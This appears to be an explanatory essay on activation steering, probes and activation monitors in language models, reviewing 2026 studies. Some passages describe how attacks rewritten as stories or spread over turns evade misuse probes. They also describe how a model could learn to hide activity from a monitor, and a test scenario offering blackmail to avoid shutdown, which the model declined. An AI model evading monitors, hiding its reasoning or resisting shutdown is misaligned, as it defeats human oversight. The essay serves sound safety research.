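# Whether a Language Model's Internal Representations Regulate Its Decisions, and Whether Steering Them Makes It More Reliable

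## Activations, steering and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do AI agents, which use the text output to send emails, run code or operate other software. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts that a person can name, such as a country, a mood or the riskiness of a request. Researchers can find these patterns, read them, and overwrite them while the model runs.

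If a pattern of activations for "this is risky" governs whether an agent goes ahead, strengthening that pattern might make the agent more careful, with no retraining and very little extra computation. Researchers call this activation steering. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of that field, warns that even a mechanism located and confirmed by experiment does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Getting from finding a pattern to making a model dependable involves several separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

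### From tokens to a choice

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a language model processes text in five stages. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number, such as 1777 for "cat". A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The layers of the transformer, the dominant design for language models, then adjust the vector based on the surrounding text. Next, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the program picks a token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

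Most of the work happens in the layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is:

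new h = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h))

Since layers only add to the residual stream, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer stays in the sum, where all later layers can use it, unless one of them adds something that cancels it. Braun experimented on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. It has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

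After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector, h, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens have a non-negligible probability, and let w be the row for the first minus the row for the second. The difference between their scores is then w·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products), and the probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), which is one half when the scores are equal.

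An agent's decision to delete a file or send a message takes many tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, and that behaviour spread over a long output is still difficult to isolate. Experimenters therefore tend either to reduce the decision to one answer, "A" or "B", or to count outcomes over many rollouts, which are complete runs of a prompt or task.

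### Directions, probes and edits

A direction is a fixed vector that researchers take to represent a concept. They measure how strongly the concept is present by how far an activation extends along that direction. This assumes that the model encodes the concept linearly, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which is true of only some concepts. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property of the text from the activations. The weights of a linear probe are themselves a direction.

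A more common way to obtain a direction is to take a difference of means:

v = (mean activation on examples with the behaviour) − (mean activation on examples without it)

Braun gives an example pair of prompts for short-sightedness. Both offer a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred after a week, but one ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher records the activation at that letter in each. The prompts are otherwise identical, so the difference between the two activations should capture impatience, along with the difference between an "A" and a "B". Averaging over many pairs, with the impatient answer sometimes labelled "A" and sometimes "B", removes most of the difference due to the letters. Braun used 250 examples per vector.

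With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene in several ways. Steering adds it to the activations while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength, which papers often give as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. Braun added the vector at layer 13, at every step of generation. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along v and leaves the rest alone:

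h becomes h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A swap exchanges two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), read how far the activation extends along each of two directions, exchange the two amounts and write them back, leaving everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. For directions a and b of length one at right angles to each other, that comes to:

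h becomes h + (h·b − h·a)(a − b)

*Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, a press report on this work in The Decoder, gives an example in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Ablating "spider" could at best have shown that Claude stops answering 8. With a swap, researchers can also predict the new answer, so a successful swap is harder to explain as general damage to the model.

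### A toy example

Suppose a model's final activation has two numbers and the model is choosing between the tokens "act" and "decline". The first number tracks how urgently the request calls for action, and the second tracks how risky the action looks. Let w = (1, −2), so that a unit of risk counts against acting twice as much as a unit of urgency counts for it.

To find the risk direction, a researcher runs two requests with and without a warning sign in the text. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and (3, 2) with the sign, and (1, 1) and (3, 1) without it. The difference of means is (0, 1). Here is what adding or ablating that direction does:

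| Input | Edit | Activation afterwards | Score for "act" over "decline" | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | none | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| (3, 1) | add (0, 1) | (3, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| (3, 1) | ablate (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| (6, 1) | none | (6, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| (6, 1) | add (0, 1) | (6, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |

On the first input, as hoped, adding risk makes the model decline, and removing the risk component moves the model further toward acting, so the component was counting against action. On the more urgent request, the same addition also lowers the score by 2 points, but the model still acts. Any strength above 0.5 would reverse the first decision, while the second needs more than 2. The direction has the same meaning and the same effect on the score in both cases, so the edit fails on the second input only because the starting score was further from zero.

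Real models are less obliging. Researchers usually intervene in the middle layers, and the layers above can amplify, distort or undo the change.

### Carrying, influencing and regulating

A representation is a pattern in a model's activations that carries information about something. It carries information about risk if an observer can recover the risk level from it. It influences a decision if changing it changes the decision. It regulates a decision if the model ordinarily uses it to make that decision and changing it alters the decision predictably.

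In the toy model, neither a successful probe nor successful steering shows that ordinary decisions depend on a number. Suppose the activation has a third number, equal to 1 when the request is in French and 0 otherwise, and its weight in w is 0. A probe can read the language perfectly from this number, but editing it never changes the choice. Now suppose there is a fourth number with a weight of −2 that happens to stay at 0 on every real input. Adding 1 to it lowers the score by 2, just as adding risk does. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that this number was the model's sense of caution, although no ordinary decision ever depended on it. Barez and colleagues warn that in real steering experiments, too, an added vector can produce the desired behaviour through unintended pathways. They count successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the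 behaviour.

Ablation would show that the model doesn't use the fourth number, since removing a component that is already zero changes nothing. But ablation can also miss information that the model does use, because a backup may take over. Suppose the model kept two copies of the risk level and used whichever was larger. Ablating one copy would leave every decision unchanged, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the copy was unused.

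How much of the activation a claim covers also matters. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, treat steering as a problem of causal mediation, in which the input affects the activations and the activations affect the output. They note that all information flowing from input to output passes through the complete residual stream at any given layer. It is therefore trivially true that the whole stream, taken over all token positions, regulates everything the model does. A claim that a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions regulates a decision is more informative.

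### The argument in steps

The case for steering as a route to reliability runs as follows.

1. The activations contain information about the matter at hand, such as the risk of an action.
2. The model uses that information when it decides.
3. Changing the representation changes the decision in the intended way.
4. The change works across the inputs the model will meet.
5. Nothing else important breaks.
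6. Therefore the edit makes the model's behaviour more reliable.

Probes give evidence about whether the information is present in the model's activations. Careful researchers test a probe on new examples and compare it with one trained on random labels, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise. Even then, the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple for the way the model stores it.

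Early probing work largely took for granted that the model uses the information a probe finds, according to Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*. Probing measures only how predictable a property is, so researchers pair it with causal tests, which replace or delete an internal component and measure how much the output changes, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The studies Belinkov reviews gave mixed answers. One, on subject-verb agreement, concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while another, which removed grammatical properties, concluded that they do not always do so. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared the methods directly, using probes on 12,800 language-inference examples and interventions at the same locations. The interventions identified only a few places where the information had a causal effect.

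Causal tests depend on the quality of their edits, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews two known faults in these edits. An edit can leave the target information recoverable, or it can damage other properties that correlate with the target. Incomplete removal makes a representation look less important than it is, while collateral damage makes it look more important. A single ablation result is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it shows an effect, if neither fault has been checked for.

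To test whether editing changes the decision as intended, researchers can use swaps and steering at several strengths, stating the expected change in advance. Random vectors of the same length are a sensible comparison because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output.

Testing whether the effect holds across inputs requires many prompts. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called coverage, the share of inputs on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect. Coverage depends heavily on which effect is required. In the toy model, it is 100% if the intervention must shift the score by one point, and 50% if it must change the decision. Steering vectors can also work on average yet have a negligible or even opposite effect on some prompts, as Braun describes.

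Detecting side effects requires testing behaviours that the edit was not supposed to change. The survey measures this with specificity, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A high score doesn't prove that the edit had no side effects, because the controls include only behaviours that someone thought to test. Side effects often come from the examples used to compute the steering direction. If the toy requests with a warning sign had also been one point less urgent than the others, the difference of means would have been (−1, 1), and steering for caution would also have weakened the model's response to urgency.

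Testing whether steering makes a model more reliable requires comparing its failure rate with and without the edit, on tasks like those it will actually face, and preferably with its failure rate under a plain written instruction too. Failures must include needless refusals. Consider a third request in the toy model, mild and entirely safe, with h = (1, 0). Its score is 1, the same as for the risky request (3, 1), and adding (0, 1) also lowers it to −1, so the model now declines a harmless request. The edit has made the model more cautious, but not necessarily more reliable. A guarantee would also require a bound on how often the behaviour fails, the conditions under which the bound holds, and the evidence or proof for it.

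For the prompts in a test set, an engineer needs to know only that adding a vector reduces failures, not whether the model ordinarily uses the representation being edited to make its decisions. Whether the model uses it matters for untested prompts. Evidence that the representation regulates the model's decisions gives some reason to expect the same edit to work on new prompts, because the model should use the same representation there. If the edit reduces failures by an accidental route, there is no such reason. Even when the representation does regulate decisions, the edit may fail on a new prompt, since other parts of the network can compensate for it and the strength that suits one input may be wrong for the next.

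### Monitoring without editing

A monitor is a probe, or some other reading of the activations, that runs alongside a model in use and flags suspect behaviour. Monitoring requires much weaker assumptions than steering. The information has to be present in the activations, and the reading has to stay accurate on the inputs that arrive in practice, but the model need not use that information. In the toy model, the number that marks French text would detect the language perfectly, even though it would be useless for steering. Barez and colleagues defend probes for hidden backdoors on these grounds, arguing that a safety filter has to detect danger and can do so without explaining the mechanism.

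A monitor reads activations without changing them, so it cannot corrupt the model's answer as a badly chosen steering vector can. But when it flags something, the system around the model may halt the output, substitute a refusal or call in a person, so each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Missed cases are harder to notice because a monitor produces no error when it stops tracking its target. Someone who knows which features a monitor uses can also look for inputs that avoid them, and a model may learn to hide the activity if its developers train it while the monitor is running. A monitor therefore needs testing on unfamiliar and hostile inputs, just as an edit does, even though using one doesn't require showing that the activations cause the behavior.

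## Reading decisions from activations: probes, monitors and audits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a passage called a chain of thought. If a probe can predict the decision from activations that precede this passage, information about the decision was present before the model wrote any reasoning. Two studies from 2026 tested for this, then steered along the direction they had found to check whether it also affects the decision.

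### A tool call, predicted before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup. It tests two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call, from Nvidia, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which is sometimes empty. The right action is to call a tool in about 57% of cases. In the rest, it is to answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the tools can't do the job. The other benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple solvable requests with requests that none of the available tools fit.

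They recorded the residual stream just before the first reasoning token of each example and trained linear probes on these activations to predict whether the model would call a tool. The label was whether the model did call one, regardless of whether that was the right decision. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen tool-call case scores higher than a randomly chosen no-call case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking). On held-out examples, the AUC was above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 for the fourth.

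For probes trained at later positions, the AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The early reading agreed with the final one in over 80% of cases. That is a strong result, but the decision could still have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

For the steering check, Esakkiraja and colleagues used the difference of means between tool calls and non-calls, adding it to induce calls or subtracting it to suppress them, on 100 held-out examples per condition. At the highest strength they tried, these shares of decisions flipped:

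| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the flips are not just the effect of any large change to the activations. But the steering strengths were large. As the paper defines the vector, a strength of 1 would move the average no-call activation to the average tool-call activation, and the highest strengths in the table were 12 and, for GLM on BFCL, 30. At a strength of 4, only 3% to 16% of decisions flipped in the three settings that used it. If the decision ordinarily depended on this one direction, moving activations by four times the gap between those averages should have flipped far more. On When2Call,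 suppression in GLM stayed at about 10% at every strength tested.

When steering flipped a decision, the reasoning that followed often rationalised the new one. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it set the volume to 100 and argued that this must be what the user wanted. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

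### An answer, predicted before the chain of thought

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked the same question about answers to yes-or-no problems. They tested five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and simple logical deduction. Each task had 500 training and 500 test examples. They applied a difference-of-means probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step".

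The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social judgement, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that deduction is harder to predict because models gain most from reasoning on that task, so they probably work out the answer while writing. This explanation fits the differences between the four tasks, but it fits the differences between models on deduction less well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 65% to 90% correct, yet its answers were the easiest to predict, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict.

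They also altered the written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. Substituting a subtly wrong argument had a much larger effect. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, it changed between 52% and 78% of answers. A representation can therefore predict a model's answer almost perfectly in normal use, even though text the model reads afterwards can change that answer.

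In every pairing, steering along the probe direction flipped answers more often than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. In the smaller models, flip rates for random directions levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task. The conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering flipped over 50% of answers, but the more important measure is the margin over random directions. That margin was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random steering disturbed them less.

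When steering produced a wrong answer, the text sometimes contained a made-up premise ("Lionel Messi is a basketball player") and sometimes correct premises followed by a conclusion that contradicted them. Stronger steering more often produced both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every position after the prompt, including the answer tokens. They acknowledge that some of the effect may be a direct push on the final "A" or "B", unrelated to an early commitment.

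Their test on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, came out differently. A probe still predicted its anachronism answers with an AUC above 0.9, but steering along that direction flipped hardly more answers than steering in a random direction. Reasoning models may rely more on what they write, or the steering method may have been wrong for this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering tests because they judged that its mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, needs a different technique.

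### What a high probe score leaves open

Activations recorded before the first generated token depend only on the prompt and the model's weights. If a researcher runs the same prompt twice with random sampling, the model may call the tool once and decline once, but the probe's reading will be identical. So these probes predict a tendency that the prompt creates, but their predictions don't establish that the model has already decided whether to call the tool.

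It also follows that a classifier reading only the prompt could, in principle, do just as well. On When2Call, an empty tool list is nearly enough to determine the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare layers and token positions but report no text-only classifier, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.95 comes from cues that a keyword rule would catch. A text baseline would show whether reading activations has any advantage over reading the request, though the finding that the activations contain the information would stand either way.

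Another possibility is that the probe tracks a correlate of the decision, such as the correct answer. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 87% of the anachronism questions correctly. A probe that perfectly detected only the correct answer would disagree with the model on the other 13%, and its AUC for predicting the model's answer would be about 0.87. The measured AUC was 1.000 to three decimals, so this probe tracks the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Cox and colleagues think it picks up a general concept such as "impossible", which in context is enough to determine the answer.

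A probe may read a representation that follows the model's answer but has no part in producing it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Linear truth probes, which researchers hope to use as lie detectors, moved toward "true" on the same statements. But removing the truth directions shrank the persona's effect by at most 13%, and in some models not at all. Anyone who inferred from the probes that the answers changed because the models' representation of truth had changed would therefore have been largely mistaken. A probe placed where the model produces its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted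 for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, and tested only linear probes. Another part of the network could also have taken over from the directions he removed, hiding their role. Still, a correlation of 0.94 alongside an effect below a fifth is evidence that a probe can be very accurate without having found the cause.

The standard form of the random-label comparison is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can score well only by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, is a better measure than raw accuracy. Memorising raises accuracy most when the same items appear in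 both the training and test data. A difference-of-means probe has little capacity to memorise because it is computed from only two averages.

Control tasks don't help when a probe relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is absent elsewhere. If most of the tool-call examples come from the same few templates, a probe can learn to recognize the templates, and held-out examples built from them won't reveal this. Researchers need to test the probe on different kinds of inputs, and the best evidence on how probes perform there comes from companies that run them on real traffic.

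### Monitors for misuse on production models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed on user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Every test set contained a different kind of data from the training set. The table gives error rates for a plain linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, for the design the team selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the text.

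| Test inputs | Error counted | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | false alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
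| Attacks spread over several turns | misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe caught 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of long ones. It misses long attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens. If the probe gives +10 to each token of a harmful request and −1 to every other token, adding a 100-token request to 900,000 tokens of harmless code raises the average score only from −1 to about −0.999.

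Taking the maximum score instead of the average solves this but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to set off an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. One of the maximum-based probes that Kramár and colleagues trained missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, they selected a design that takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and reports the highest one. Training an attention-based probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

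Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Its overall error was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error fell below that of Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods could change with more data.

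Adaptive attacks remain a problem. Another Gemini model wrote each of the rewritten attacks in the last row in a single attempt, and 42% of them got past the selected probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe, built by the AI company Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, and it updates a running summary at each token. The researchers split conversations with agents into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. This lets the probe distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of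 harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Under the same limit, another language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% by reading the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

This is the opposite of Google's result, where the language model did slightly better. Training may explain part of the gap, since the probe had a million examples of what Reflection AI's policy does and doesn't allow. The labels also call for some caution, because a language model produced them by working through a fixed set of policy questions, and any chunk on which the possible outcomes disagreed went unlabelled. The 93.1% therefore measures agreement with a careful automated judge on the cases it labelled. Borderline requests, where defensive and offensive work look alike, are the most likely to have been left out.

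Alfano and colleagues also replayed adaptive attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had run against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. They leave open how the probe would fare against attackers who optimise against its score.

### Readings in words: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced autoencoders that produce a short written description of any activation without needing labels. Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

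The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error between h and the reconstruction. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

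The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for guessing the average activation every time and 1 is perfect recovery. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable because the verbalizer is first trained on text summaries and then penalised for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that they don't work as a private code.

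In one audit case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, often before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated, and they found such examples in the data. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method that traces causal influence through the network supported this account.

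Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions causally. They edited the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the two outputs. In a couplet where Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", editing the description to refer to a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. In a toy task, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number, but changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the answer's tokens.

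The method's weakness is that its descriptions include made-up details. They misquote the prompt, name people who do not appear in it, and cite invented sources. The rate of false claims is substantial, and more training did not reduce it. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable than isolated ones, so auditors look for repeated themes and then check them by other means. Auditors most want claims about the model's internal state, but these cannot be checked against the prompt's text as claims about the prompt can.

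The hardest case is evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test even though its output never says so. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it declined without voicing suspicion, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the scenario as constructed. To test these readings, the researchers varied conditions that should change the model's suspicion, for example by making test scenarios more realistic, and the readings changed as expected. To check for false alarms, they applied the same measure to 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts and flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. That is encouraging, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

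The text-only baseline matters here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that a language model given the whole input would probably score well on the tasks they used to track the method's progress. Those tasks show that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they were not designed to show that an auditor learns more from activations than from the transcript. The audits give better evidence for that, since nobody had found the cause of the Russian replies by reading the text. On a benchmark in which an AI auditor investigates a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with these descriptions also found the cause more often than auditors without them.

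### Single neurons as detectors

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program test how much the model's own neurons can reveal without the labels that probes need or the heavy training that autoencoders need. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a single number a from the residual stream and adds a times a fixed vector w back in, so the MLP's contribution is the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … over its neurons. Each neuron is in effect a small steering vector that the model itself switches on and off.

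In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons in open models using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts from the Jacobian lens, a tool for interpreting activation vectors as words. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. If these results hold, a team facing a new kind of misuse could use neurons to detect it from the first day, then switch to a trained probe once it had labelled examples.

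Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

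Neurons also have an advantage over probes as evidence that the model uses information rather than merely representing it. A probe may find a direction that no later layer uses, whereas a neuron's activation determines how much of its output vector the model adds to the residual stream. Later layers may still not use that addition, so an active neuron is weaker evidence than an edit that changes the output.

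The same study found a larger-scale example of information that is present but unused. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, though they would have passed a test based on the models' answers.

### Whether a flag makes a model more reliable

A monitor can improve reliability only if its error rates are known for the traffic it will see and something acts on its flags. On short prompts, the selected Gemini probe misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 requests will include 100 attacks, and the probe will catch about 91 of them. It will also flag about 700 harmless requests, so only roughly one flag in nine will be correct.

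If the system refuses everything the probe flags, it prevents 91 harmful answers and creates 700 needless refusals. Let p be the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate, f the false alarm rate, and c the cost of a harmful answer relative to a needless refusal. Blocking reduces the total cost only when

c > (1 − p)f / (pd)

Here that means c must be above about 7.7, which most developers would accept for cyberattacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the threshold rises to about 77 with the same probe. If attackers rewrite their requests as stories, the probe catches 58 in 100 instead of 91. Having a language model or a person check flagged requests again reduces needless refusals, so the calculation should include the cost and errors of that second check.

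The drop to 0.56% that Alfano and colleagues estimate counts an attack as caught if the probe flags it by the end of the response, so the figure applies only where the system holds output back until the probe has finished. If a system streams text to the user as the model writes it, or runs each command as soon as the agent issues it, some of the harm is done before a late flag arrives.

These monitors also target misuse by people, not a model's own mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. The tool-call probe doesn't detect such mistakes either. It predicts whether the model will call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9, but not whether it should. To catch errors, developers would have to train a probe on labelled mistakes or compare the tool-call probe's prediction with an independent check, such as whether any available tool fits the request. But the system could apply the same check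 to the call itself, which is available in plain text before it runs. Predicting the call early would mainly save the computation spent on reasoning.

The case for monitoring activations is stronger where the output doesn't reveal the problem, as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, or where checking all the text would cost too much. The language-switching case shows that reading activations can also improve reliability by leading researchers to a fault in the training data, which they can then correct. Training the model against the monitor puts these benefits at risk. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, raises this worry about audits.

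## Swapping and removing representations to see which decisions depend on them

Probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find. The direct test is to change a representation and see whether the decision changes with it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran many such tests on Anthropic's production models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the study in July 2026 and asked outside experts to review it, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda and his students also repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

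### The Jacobian lens

A difference-of-means direction requires labelled examples for each concept. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces directions for every token in the vocabulary at once by measuring what a change at a middle layer tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

Take the activation h at some layer ℓ and token position t, and nudge one of its numbers slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge. The Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in h. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each and averaged:

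J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then multiplied J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that belongs to one token, and these are the J-lens vectors. To read an activation, they scored it against all of them:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

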